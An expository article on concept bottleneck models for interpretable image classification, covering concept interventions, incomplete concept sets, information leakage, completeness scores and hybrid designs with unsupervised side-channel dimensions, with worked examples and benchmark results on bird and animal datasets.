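# Concept Embedding Models and Concept Bottlenecks with Residual Side Channels

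## Concept bottlenecks and incomplete concept sets

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first estimates a list of properties that people have named in advance, such as "black wings" or "large", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Researchers call these properties concepts, and they call the layer that holds them the bottleneck because everything the last step receives passes through it. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to "raven" through intermediate values that have no human-readable labels. In a CBM, a user can read the concept estimates and change one to see how the answer changes.

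Systems that recognised faces and animals through named attributes date from 2009, but networks trained end to end soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of a standard network to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit disagreed with its concept. They tested this on knee x-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds.

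### The two halves and how they learn

In a concept bottleneck model that identifies bird species, the input x is a photograph, for example of a raven, stored as an array of pixel values. The concept encoder g turns x into one predicted value per concept, written ĉ = g(x). Human annotators supply the true values, c, for training. The label predictor f then predicts the species from ĉ. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, f was a single linear layer with one weight per concept for each species, so a user could read off how much "black beak" counted towards "raven".

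Suppose the only concepts are black wings, black beak and large. A raven's true values are (1, 1, 1) and a crow's are (1, 1, 0), since the two birds look alike apart from size. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022) also uses this pair as an illustration. For the raven photograph, the encoder might output (0.97, 0.94, 0.20). These are soft concept values, probabilities between 0 and 1. A hard CBM rounds them to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives them. Some models instead pass on the logit, the raw score from which the network computes the probability, because this makes training easier.

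There are three standard ways to train the two halves. Independent training fits f on the true concept values and g on the images, so f doesn't receive g's imperfect estimates until test time. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's outputs, so f can adapt to g's errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network, and a very large λ approaches sequential training.

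The choice of training method affects accuracy. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues measured species errors of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for the same network with no concept penalty. Joint training did best of the three because it could move the concept values away from their labels when that helped predict the species.

### Correcting a concept

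A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the true one at test time and recomputes the label. In the raven photograph, the third value is wrong, perhaps because nothing in the picture shows the bird's scale. From (0.97, 0.94, 0.20), the label predictor outputs "crow". A birdwatcher who can tell that the bird is large overwrites 0.20 with 1. The label predictor runs again on (0.97, 0.94, 1) and outputs "raven". The encoder does not run again, and the other two values stay the same.

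In real bird models, many concepts are alternatives to each other (red wing, black wing, brown wing), so experimenters usually correct a whole group together, as if a person had answered "what colour is the wing?". Where f takes logits, no obvious number means "true", so Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of that concept's training logits for "absent" and the 95th for "present". The researchers copied the correct values from the dataset instead of asking a person for them.

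Even so, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on the x-ray task, which grades arthritis on a four-level scale. Independent training did better once every concept was correct, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values, but slightly worse when no concepts were corrected.

Three measurements recur in this literature:

- **Concept accuracy** is the share of concept values that the encoder gets right. It can flatter the encoder. In the bird data a typical concept is present about once for every nine times it is absent, so a model that always answered "absent" would score about 90%.
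- **Concept ROC-AUC** avoids this. It is the probability that the encoder gives a higher score to a random photograph with the concept than to a random photograph without it, usually averaged over all concepts. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.
- **The intervention curve** plots task accuracy against the share of concepts corrected, from none to all. A steep curve means that corrections get through to the answer, and a flat one means that the label predictor is getting its information from somewhere else. Researchers call this responsiveness intervenability.

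### When the concepts leave something out

If we remove "large" from the list, the raven and the crow both have true values (1, 1), so f must give them the same label. It will be wrong about one of the species, and if the two are equally common, it will be right about half of these birds. Neither a bigger encoder nor a birdwatcher who corrects every concept on the list would help. In general, the best accuracy that true concept values allow is Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c), which f reaches by predicting the most common label for each pattern of values c.

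A concept set with this defect is incomplete: it omits information that the input holds about the task. The formal version uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. The conditional form I(Y;X|C) is the amount by which the image X reduces uncertainty about the label Y for someone who already knows the concepts C:

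I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty. Someone who knows only that the wings and beak are black has one bit of uncertainty about whether the bird is a crow or a raven, because the two are equally likely. If the photograph settles the question, no uncertainty remains, so the image provides one bit beyond the concepts. Adding "large" back to the concepts reduces that to zero. A concept set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) is greater than zero, and completeness scores are attempts to measure the shortfall in a practical way.

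Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives several reasons why adding more concepts rarely fixes an incomplete set. Labelling every training image with every concept is expensive. People also choose the concepts before they know all the tasks. For example, a list written for mammals has no reason to include "scales", which a later task of identifying reptiles might need. Automated pipelines that take concepts from large pretrained models avoid this labelling, but they still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks in their own published results, and they need concepts that have names.

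A concept set may also be incomplete because developers have good grounds to drop concepts they know are useful. Koh and colleagues started from 312 bird attributes and kept only those present in at least ten species, because rare attributes are hard to learn. This excluded any marking unique to a single species, even though a birdwatcher would want such markings. They also cut the x-ray concepts from 18 to 10 after finding that the rare ones lowered grading accuracy.

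Leakage is information in a concept representation beyond what the true concept label carries. If the concept "large" is missing, a jointly trained encoder might output 0.99 for "black beak" on ravens and 0.80 on crows. Both scores round to "present" and count as correct, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the birds apart. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that predicted concepts hold about the label once the true concepts are known. The leaked information can also be about another concept instead of the label. Leakage lifts a CBM above the ceiling just described, but a "black beak" score of 0.99 then no longer reflects only whether the beak is black.

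### The test datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three image collections. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers without birding expertise labeled its 312 attributes, with one worker per annotation, and the labels were noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows are labeled as having black wings, all crows are. Their filtering left 112 concepts in 28 groups. AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 images of 50 animals, with 85 attributes labeled per animal rather than per image.

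CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and the CBM task built on it has an incomplete concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues took the eight most evenly split attributes, made each of their 256 combinations a class, and supplied only six of the eight as concepts. If the other two were coin flips unrelated to the six, a guess based on perfect knowledge of the six would be right one time in four.

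Researchers deliberately make the concept sets of CUB and AwA2 incomplete. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) keeps a random quarter of the CUB concept groups, which leaves 22 concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven remaining groups: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. Size and wing colour are among the groups removed. The reduced AwA2 keeps nine concepts: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

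To find the highest accuracy the concepts allow, Marcou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the true concept values alone. The table compares its accuracy with that of a hard CBM and an ordinary network, both of which take photographs as input.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | True concepts, linear classifier | Hard CBM | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 100% | 69.6% | 68.6% |
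| CUB, incomplete | 200 | 22 | 84.9% | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| AwA2 | 50 | 85 | 100% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| AwA2, incomplete | 50 | 9 | 76.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% |

In the AwA2 rows, even perfect values for the nine concepts cap accuracy at 76.2%, while a network free to use the whole image reaches 92.5%. On CUB, perfect values for the 22 concepts would allow 84.9%, but the hard CBM falls 37 points short of that, so most of its errors come from mispredicted concepts. A likely reason is that a short list has little redundancy, so the other concepts often cannot make up for one mistake as they can when there are 112. When the list shrank, the hard CBM's concept ROC-AUC on CUB fell only from 97.8% to 97.0% while its species accuracy fell by more than 20 points, so the concept scores barely reflect these problems.

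Accuracy with an incomplete concept set depends heavily on the training mode. In the 2023 experiments on incomplete CUB, independently trained CBMs reached 44.8%, while jointly trained ones reached 59.7% with probabilities in the bottleneck and 68.4% with logits. Joint training was already 15 to 18 points ahead with the full concept list, so leakage making up for the missing concepts can't explain the whole difference. Much of the lead has another source, such as adapting to the encoder's errors.

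CUB's concept set is complete for the majority-vote labels, but probably far from complete for what a person would write down about one photograph. The majority vote gives every bird of a species the same profile, so if no two species share a profile, the concepts identify the species by construction. This explains the 100% in the table. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports a far lower ceiling. The best of its linear, neural and tree-based classifiers got 37.5% from concepts alone. A number that low makes sense only if the concept values differ between photographs of the same species, as crowdworkers' raw answers do. Intervention results on CUB have the same problem, because each correction copies in the species' majority-vote profile. Koh and colleagues called their own CUB intervention results optimistic for this reason.

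### Two ways to put the information back

If the list of concepts cannot be completed, the alternative is to let the missing information reach the label predictor some other way. Concept embedding models represent each concept, such as "black beak", with a learned vector instead of a single number, which leaves room for detail that a yes or no cannot carry. Hybrid CBMs keep the concept values as they are and add unlabelled dimensions beside them, which training can use to encode whatever helps the task.

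Koh and colleagues had already suggested a similar design in 2020, with a direct side channel from the input to the label for use when concepts are incomplete. They pointed out that the side channel may also encode a listed concept. In that case, when a birdwatcher sets "large" to 1, the side channel still passes "not large" to the label predictor, and the prediction may well stay "crow".

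## Completeness scores: does a concept set suffice?

Before adding a side channel, a developer needs to know how much the concept list leaves out. The conditional information I(Y;X|C) defines this gap, but computing it would require the true probability of every label given every possible image. Researchers instead use completeness scores, which compare a predictor's performance using only the concepts to a reference, such as an ordinary network's accuracy. The 22 concepts of incomplete CUB score 0.74, 0.85 or 1.31, depending on the concept values and reference used.

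### Accuracy recovered from the concepts

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for ordinary networks, which have no concept layer. An earlier method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), checks whether nudging a network's inner values towards a concept raises its score for a class. It can show that ten concepts matter to the network without showing that those ten are enough. The completeness score fills this gap in four steps:

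1. Cut the trained network f at an inner layer. The part before the cut, φ, turns an input into activations, the values at that layer. The part after it, h, turns activations into class probabilities, so f(x) = h(φ(x)). In image networks, the layer usually holds one activation vector per patch of the image. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, has 49 patches with 512 numbers each.
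2. Represent each concept as a direction in activation space, a vector c_j of length 1. The inner product of a patch's activations with c_j shows how closely the patch matches the concept. Set inner products below a threshold β to zero, because a low value means only that the patch doesn't match. Scale each patch's values to unit length and join them into one list, the concept scores v(x).
3. Fit a function g that turns the concept scores back into activations, and pass its output through h, which stays fixed. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units for g.
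4. Compare the accuracy of this detour with that of the original network.

The score for concepts c₁, …, c_m is

η = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a_r) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a_r)

where sup_g means the best result over all functions g, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a network picks the right one of ten equally common animals 90% of the time, and the best g gets 70% from the concepts. Guessing gets 10%, so the score is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. Without the subtraction, useless concepts would score 0.11 rather than 0.

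Keeping h fixed takes less computation than training a new classifier. It also ties the result to the network under study, since the recovered activations have to work as inputs to that network's later layers.

Yeh and colleagues use an XOR example to show why a concept set needs its own score. An input has m yes-or-no features, each an independent coin flip, and each feature is a concept. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of features are "yes". All m concepts together determine the output, so the full set scores 1. If one is missing, the output is still 50–50 because it depends on the unseen coin flip, so the remaining concepts score 0, the same as having none.

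A developer therefore can't tell from a low score whether one concept is missing or most of them. Someone adding concepts one at a time would see no improvement in the score until the last. TCAV can also miss these concepts, because it assumes each concept pushes the output in a consistent direction, but in XOR each feature's effect depends on all the others.

### Searching for complete concepts

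The same idea can serve as a training objective. Yeh and colleagues search for concept directions that let g recover the right label, and add a term that favours directions a person could interpret:

maximise over c₁, …, c_m and g: log h_y(g(v(x))) + R(c)

R(c) = λ₁ · (average match between each concept and its K closest patches) − λ₂ · (average similarity between pairs of concepts)

The log-probability of the correct label replaces accuracy, which gradient descent can't optimise directly. The λ₁ term pulls each concept towards a tight cluster of patches, so a person looking at the closest patches is more likely to spot a common theme. The λ₂ term discourages duplicate concepts. K is half the average class size. The search is much faster than training a network from scratch because it updates only the concept vectors and g. Concepts aren't labelled in advance; a person looks at the closest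 patches afterwards and decides what, if anything, to call them.

### Dividing the score among concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, assigns each concept a share of the completeness score. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

s_i = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {c_i}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other concepts. It equals the average gain in completeness from adding concept i, across all possible orders of adding the concepts.

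Suppose concept A alone scores 0.5, concept B alone scores 0.3, and both together score 0.9. If A comes first it adds 0.5, and if it comes after B it adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so its share is the average, 0.55. B adds either 0.3 or 0.4, so its share is 0.35. In a two-feature XOR, each concept scores 0 alone but the pair scores 1, so each gets a share of 0.5.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies these four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the score of the full set, as 0.55 and 0.35 add up to 0.9. Under symmetry, two concepts that make the same difference to every subset get equal shares. The dummy axiom gives zero to a concept that never changes the score. Additivity means that when a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares under those two scores.

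Computing these shares exactly means scoring every subset, and 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets. Yeh and colleagues instead estimated the shares with a regression over a sample of subsets. They also defined a per-class version that uses only inputs from one class, to show which concepts the network relies on to recognize, say, a squirrel.

### Shapes, animals and film reviews

To test the search on data with known concepts, Yeh and colleagues generated images with up to 15 shapes, each present with probability one half and in a random colour. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, such as "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both", which together depended on only five of the shapes. They searched for five concepts and compared the results with those of k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions along which activations vary most) and two versions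 of ACE, a method that groups similar image segments and treats each group as a concept.

Twenty graduate students looked at the ten closest patches for each discovered concept and picked the shape they had in common. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each method. They identified all 5 relevant shapes with the completeness-based search, compared with averages of 3.9 for PCA, 3.75 for k-means, and 3.0 and 2.75 for the two versions of ACE. The students agreed with each other almost as often on the other methods' concepts, between 4.4 and 4.75 times out of 5. Many of those concepts were clear enough to name, but they repeated each other or matched shapes with no effect on the labels. The test was made easier by requesting the same number of concepts as there were relevant shapes.

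"On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks" explains a network that classifies photographs of 50 animal species with 90% accuracy. The paper starts from 70 concepts and keeps 53 after removing near-duplicates. Several are backgrounds. One matches patches of grass and is important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and another matches sky or ocean. Few people would list grass as a concept for recognising animals, so a hand-written list could easily miss something this network relies on.

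The last test used IMDB film reviews and a small convolutional network that labelled them positive or negative, again with 90% accuracy. Each patch was ten consecutive words. Four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy when chance is 50%. Two of the concepts were negative, one containing outright condemnation ("worst", "awful") and the other milder complaints ("not", "too", "even").

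To check that the concepts affected the network, Yeh and colleagues appended five fragments close to one concept to every test review. Before this, the average output, where 1 is positive, was 0.516. Fragments of condemnation lowered it to 0.103, and milder complaints lowered it to 0.364. The two positive concepts raised it to 0.594 and 0.678.

The milder concept had a higher ConceptSHAP value than condemnation (0.306 versus 0.280), although condemnation moved the output much more. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept catches weakly negative reviews that condemnation misses. A concept's share of the completeness score is therefore a poor guide to how far it can change a prediction. The four published values add up to 0.90 rather than the 0.97 that the efficiency axiom requires, possibly because they are estimates.

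### Information instead of accuracy

A concept set can match a network's accuracy and still leave something out. Suppose the concepts make "raven" 60% likely, and the photograph would move that to 55% or 65%. "Raven" remains the best guess either way, so accuracy doesn't change, yet the photograph holds information about the label that the concepts lack. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticised the accuracy-based score on these grounds and proposed a ratio of information instead:

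completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

The numerator is the information the concepts give about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the input together give about it. The denominator equals the numerator plus I(Y;X|C), so the ratio is 1 if and only if the concept set is complete. The ratio can't exceed 1, because adding the input never reduces the information.

In an example with four equally common bird species, two are black (crow and raven) and two are white (swan and egret), and the only concept is "black". A photograph always identifies the species, so it supplies two bits of information about it. The concept supplies one bit, so the ratio is 0.5. The accuracy-based formula gives (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33, because the best guess from the concept is right half the time and chance is 25%.

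Havasi and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a hard CBM with a side channel z, a set of unnamed yes-or-no variables that the encoder infers from the input. They then train a second small network, the amortization network, to guess z from the concepts alone. The label predictor runs twice, with z from the input and with z from the amortization network. If L_x and L_c are the average losses in these two cases (the negative log-probability of the correct label), the estimate is

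completeness ≈ (H(Y) − L_c) / (H(Y) − L_x)

For 200 equally common species, H(Y) is 7.64 bits. If the loss is 1 bit when z comes from the photograph and 2 bits when z is guessed from the concepts, the completeness estimate is (7.64 − 2) / (7.64 − 1) = 0.85.

Both brackets understate the true information unless the trained networks are perfect, and the two shortfalls may not cancel. The main danger is that a poorly trained side channel adds almost no information beyond the concepts, so the two losses are nearly equal and an incomplete concept set looks complete.

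Havasi and colleagues tested the estimate on CBMs trained with only part of the concept list. One task was to compute an early warning score from hospital records, which staff use to detect when a patient's vital signs are deteriorating. Concepts such as "severe hypotension" add fixed points to the score, so the full list of 22 determines it. On both this task and CUB, the estimate rose to 1 as they restored groups of concepts.

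On CUB, however, the estimate reached 1 while the accuracy from true concepts was still rising. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to concepts the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a belly that faces away from the camera. Adding belly colour to the list makes the species easier to predict from true concept values, but the estimate stays at 1 because the photograph already added nothing to those values.

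### A formula for one concept

With a single yes-or-no concept and a network that gives a yes-or-no answer, nobody needs to train g at all. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, code both the concept c and the answer h as +1 or −1 and show that the best accuracy from the concept is

S = ½ + ½ · Σ_ℓ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ), with ℓ = +1 and −1

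E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ] is the network's average answer on inputs with concept value ℓ. It is +1 or −1 if the answer is always the same and 0 if the answers split evenly. For two classes, the ceiling Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c) can be rewritten using these averages.

Suppose 20% of images contain stripes, and the network classifies 80% of those and 5% of the rest as zebras. If "zebra" counts as +1 and any other output as −1, the average output is 0.6 for images with stripes and −0.9 for images without, so S = ½ + ½ · (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.92. Someone who knew only whether an image had stripes could predict the network's output 92% of the time.

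Converting 0.92 into a completeness score requires a baseline, and the choice matters a lot. Feng and colleagues use the network's own answers as the labels, so the network's accuracy is 100% by definition. With a coin flip as the baseline, the score is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84. But the network answers "zebra" for only 20% of images, so always guessing "not zebra" is right 80% of the time without any concept. Using 0.8 as the baseline lowers the score to 0.6. A concept unrelated to zebras would also get S = 0.8, and with the coin-flip baseline it would have a completeness score of 0.6. When the classes are unequal, the share of the most common class is the safer baseline.

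Feng and colleagues also prove that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction and that, under certain assumptions, a version of TCAV measures whether it is necessary. Being a cat is necessary but not sufficient for being a Persian cat, so "cat" could rank high on TCAV for the class "Persian cat" and still leave most of the decision unexplained.

### A network or the data as the reference

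The original score measures how well concepts explain a particular network. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a variant that measures how well concepts explain a dataset. In this variant, g is any classifier from concepts to labels, and the reference is the labels, with 100% accuracy. The variant suits someone who is still choosing concepts and has no network to explain.

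Marcou and colleagues published accuracies but no completeness scores for the two incomplete benchmarks. The top half of the table repeats their accuracies, and the bottom half gives completeness scores newly calculated from them with the formula of Yeh and colleagues. The baseline is a random guess among 50 or 200 species.

| | AwA2, 9 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 2.0% | 0.5% |
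| Linear classifier on true concepts | 76.2% | 84.9% |
| Hard CBM (predicted concepts) | 68.2% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary network | 92.5% | 64.8% |
| Score, true concepts against the network | 0.82 | 1.31 |
| Score, true concepts against the data | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Score, predicted concepts against the network | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The score of 1.31 shows that predictions from the true concepts can be more accurate than those of an ordinary network. Since the true values are the same for every photograph of a species, they describe a bird's tail pattern even when the tail is out of sight. They also describe visible features that the network misses. Havasi and colleagues' ratio can't exceed 1 here because its denominator also includes the true concepts.

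On the bird photographs, the hard CBM trails the ordinary network by 17 points despite a completeness score of 1.31 with true concepts, so a score above 1 doesn't show that a model needs no side channel. With predicted concepts, the bird score drops to 0.74, almost the same as the 0.73 for animals. A developer deciding whether to add a side channel needs the score with predicted concepts, because a model in use has no true concept values until someone supplies them. The score with true concepts estimates how well the model could do if a user corrected every concept.

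Leakage raises the completeness score for predicted concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a linear classifier on the soft concept values of a jointly trained CBM got 57.2% accuracy, compared with 37.5% from the crowdworkers' own annotations. It still got 52.1% after the values were rounded to yes or no. The predicted concepts score as far more complete than the annotated ones because the model has added species information that the annotations don't contain.

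Completeness scores computed from "true" concept values depend on which labels are treated as true. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares the majority-vote labels with the original per-photograph annotations and finds that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% among the annotations the workers were most certain of, so doubtful answers explain little of the mismatch. Measured against the data, the same 112 concepts have a completeness score of 1.00 with majority-vote labels and 0.37 with per-photograph labels.

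### The choice of g

The definition uses the best possible g, but in practice the score depends on which g was trained. If the label is the XOR of two concepts, the concepts together determine it, so their score should be 1. A linear classifier, however, can get at most three of the four combinations right, and this limitation lowers the score to (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5.

When the concept values are soft, a very flexible g can instead make the score too high. It can learn to use information leaked through the exact values, so that information about size is counted as part of "black beak". Scores on hard concept values are therefore easier to interpret, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of classifier.

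Some papers use "completeness score" for a different quantity. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that process graphs, such as molecules or discussion threads. It clusters a network's activations, treats each cluster as a concept, and reports the accuracy of a decision tree that receives only the cluster assignment. This score doesn't subtract chance accuracy or divide by the network's accuracy, so the paper's average of 0.753 across seven datasets is not comparable with the 0.97 on film reviews. On a balanced two-class task, uninformative concepts would score 0.5. The score also depends on how many clusters the user chooses. On the dataset the paper examines most closely, ten clusters gave the highest score.

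### Complete but unintelligible

A high completeness score is not evidence that people can understand the concepts. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict assumptions, the directions found by PCA maximise a squared-error version of their score. PCA picks the directions along which activations vary most, and these needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. This is why Yeh and colleagues' search needs the separate term R(c).

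Even with that term, the concepts can be hard to interpret. One of the four film-review concepts has "movies", "like" and "see" as its most frequent words, and its closest fragments include "male because marie has a crush on her attractive". Yeh and colleagues think this concept captures discussion of the plot without praise or criticism. The concept accounts for 0.174 of the score, more than the one that contains "excellent" and "wonderful". They note that a high score from concepts that don't make sense to people may mean the network bases its decisions on something hard to explain.

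### Measures from 2025 and 2026

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues compares accuracies, so it doesn't measure whether the concepts reproduce a network's individual answers. If a network and a classifier using only concepts are each right on 80% of inputs but are never wrong on the same input, the score is 1, although they disagree on 40% of inputs.

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define model completeness error as the smallest root mean square gap between the network's outputs and any function of the concept representations. An error of zero is perfect. The measure needs a separate network as its reference, because a CBM's outputs are already a function of its concept values and a CBM compared with itself would always score zero.

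Nobody can search through all functions, so Kůr and colleagues derive an upper limit. A decoder tries to rebuild the network's activations from the concepts, and RE is the typical error of the rebuilt activations. FE is the typical change in the network's output when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. L is the most that the remaining layers can amplify a change in activations. Then

model completeness error ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

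If the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, the concepts must be complete. Kůr and colleagues tested these bounds on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using five concept discovery methods and sets of 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The output error was a tenth to a quarter of the bound L · RE, so the bound is safe but loose. Training new functions from the concepts to the outputs reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with the decoder, so the choice of g mattered little in that setting. Kůr and colleagues state that a separate evaluation is needed to determine whether the concepts mean anything to people.

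*ReCBM* (2026) offers a narrower measure. It describes a CBM with a module that reconstructs concepts from one another, and uses the module to search an existing concept list for a smaller sufficient set. A subset counts as sufficient if the model can use it to predict the full list of concepts and the task at least as well as it does with every concept available. This is a good way to find redundant concepts, but a subset of a badly incomplete list can pass because it is compared only with that list.

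*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) evaluates concept sets without concept labels or a fitted g. It uses a vision-language model, a network trained to match images with text, to measure the similarity between each image and each concept name. It then computes the entropy of these similarities, which is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all match about equally well. One version averages over images, and another measures how selectively the concepts pick out each class. The method takes little enough compute to screen many candidate lists before training. It doesn't replace a completeness score, because the concepts in a list can match the right images sharply while the list omits a concept needed to tell crows from ravens.

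No completeness score measures how much a model's predictions depend on its side channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model whose concepts contain everything the task needs, but whose label predictor uses only one side-channel neuron. The ratio of Havasi and colleagues is high for this model because the concepts are enough to predict that neuron, yet a user who changed a concept would see no effect on the answer. The paper therefore proposes the Sidechannel Independence Score as a separate measure of this dependence.

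## Adding unsupervised dimensions to the bottleneck

Four designs from 2021 and 2022 differ in how they add unlabelled values beside the named concepts, and the choice affects whether correcting a concept still changes the answer.

### The common form

In all four designs, one function computes the concepts c from the input x, another computes the side channel z from the same input, and the label predictor receives both. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* expresses this as one formula:

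p(y|x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

The sum runs over every combination of concept values and side-channel values, and an integral replaces it when the values are continuous.

- p(c|x) is the concept encoder. It gives the probability of each pattern of concept values for this input, and human labels guide its training.
- p(z|x) is the side-channel encoder. It gives the probability of each setting of the extra values, and no labels guide it.
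- p(y|c,z) is the label predictor, which gives the probability of each label once c and z are known.

Suppose the only concept is "black wings" and z is a single yes-or-no value that has come to track size. For a raven photograph, the encoders assign probability 0.9 to black wings and 0.8 to z = 1. The label predictor assigns "raven" a probability of 0.95 given black wings and z = 1, 0.10 given black wings and z = 0, and 0 if the wings are not black. The probability of "raven" is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.70.

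Many models output one fixed value for each concept and side-channel dimension instead of a distribution. The sum then has a single term, so the label predictor runs once.

If z had the same distribution for every input, it would carry no information about the photograph and the model would be an ordinary CBM. In the formula, z depends on x but not on c, so overwriting a concept leaves z unchanged.

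### Free neurons beside the concepts

The simplest design is the hybrid CBM, which adds γ extra neurons to the k concept neurons and passes all k + γ values to the label predictor. It uses the same training loss as a jointly trained CBM. The concept error in that loss covers only the k concept neurons, so only the label error trains the other γ.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested one free neuron on artificial data. They drew three independent numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero and computed seven input features from them, such as sin(w) + w, where w is one of the numbers. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. They then withheld the third concept.

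When the first two concepts are known, the label is certain if they agree, and either label is equally likely if they differ. Their true values therefore allow at most 75% accuracy and a ROC-AUC of 0.875, and a network trained on them reached both. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling at about 83%, which is too high.) Yet a jointly trained CBM with only the two named neurons had a ROC-AUC of 0.999. Leakage had already supplied the missing concept, so the free neuron could add almost nothing to accuracy.

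Adding the free neuron did make the named neurons somewhat purer. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well each neuron on its own predicted the withheld concept, where 0.5 means no predictive power. The two named neurons scored 0.75 and 0.74 without the free neuron and 0.68 and 0.69 with it. In a CBM that had all three concepts, the scores were 0.64 and 0.66.

The free neuron scored 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, and Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that it does not reliably learn the missing concept. The average is hard to interpret, because a neuron that encodes the concept with its sign flipped scores near 0. In some runs the free neuron also carried information about the two named concepts.

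Later hybrids were much larger. For bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added 1,680 unsupervised neurons to the 112 concepts, to match the size of their own model. Across their datasets, hybrids were about as accurate as ordinary networks or better, and much more accurate than standard CBMs when the concepts were incomplete.

### Unsupervised concepts and weights that vary by image

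Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, combined a CBM with the self-explaining neural network, an earlier model that learns its own concepts without labels. Their model, CBM-AUC, computes its output as

f(x) = θ(x) · c(x)

Here c(x) lists the named and unsupervised concept values, and θ(x) holds one weight per value. A standard linear label predictor uses the same weights for every photograph, but CBM-AUC computes new weights for each one. The side channel therefore consists of the unsupervised concepts and the weights on all the concepts, including the named ones.

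Training minimises four terms together:

1. the label error;
2. the error on the named concepts;
3. the error of a discriminator, a small network that receives one image's unsupervised concept values along with inner activations from either the same image or another, and learns to tell which. This pushes the unsupervised concepts to hold information specific to their image;
4. a stability penalty, which discourages the weights from changing sharply when the concepts change slightly, so that the model behaves almost linearly around each image.

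The model also sets the smallest unsupervised values to zero so that only a few are active at once. The bird model zeroes half of the unsupervised values.

On CUB, the species error was 19.9% for a jointly trained CBM and 17.7% for CBM-AUC with 112 named and 144 unsupervised concepts. With only 16 unsupervised concepts, CBM-AUC's error was 18.3%. CBM-AUC also differs from the CBM in having weights that vary by image, and the result with 16 unsupervised concepts suggests that these weights may account for part of the gain.

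The other test used frames from driving videos, with 21 concepts such as "traffic light is green" and four possible actions. The average F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, rose from 0.610 to 0.658. Most of the gain came from predicting left and right turns, where the CBM was weakest.

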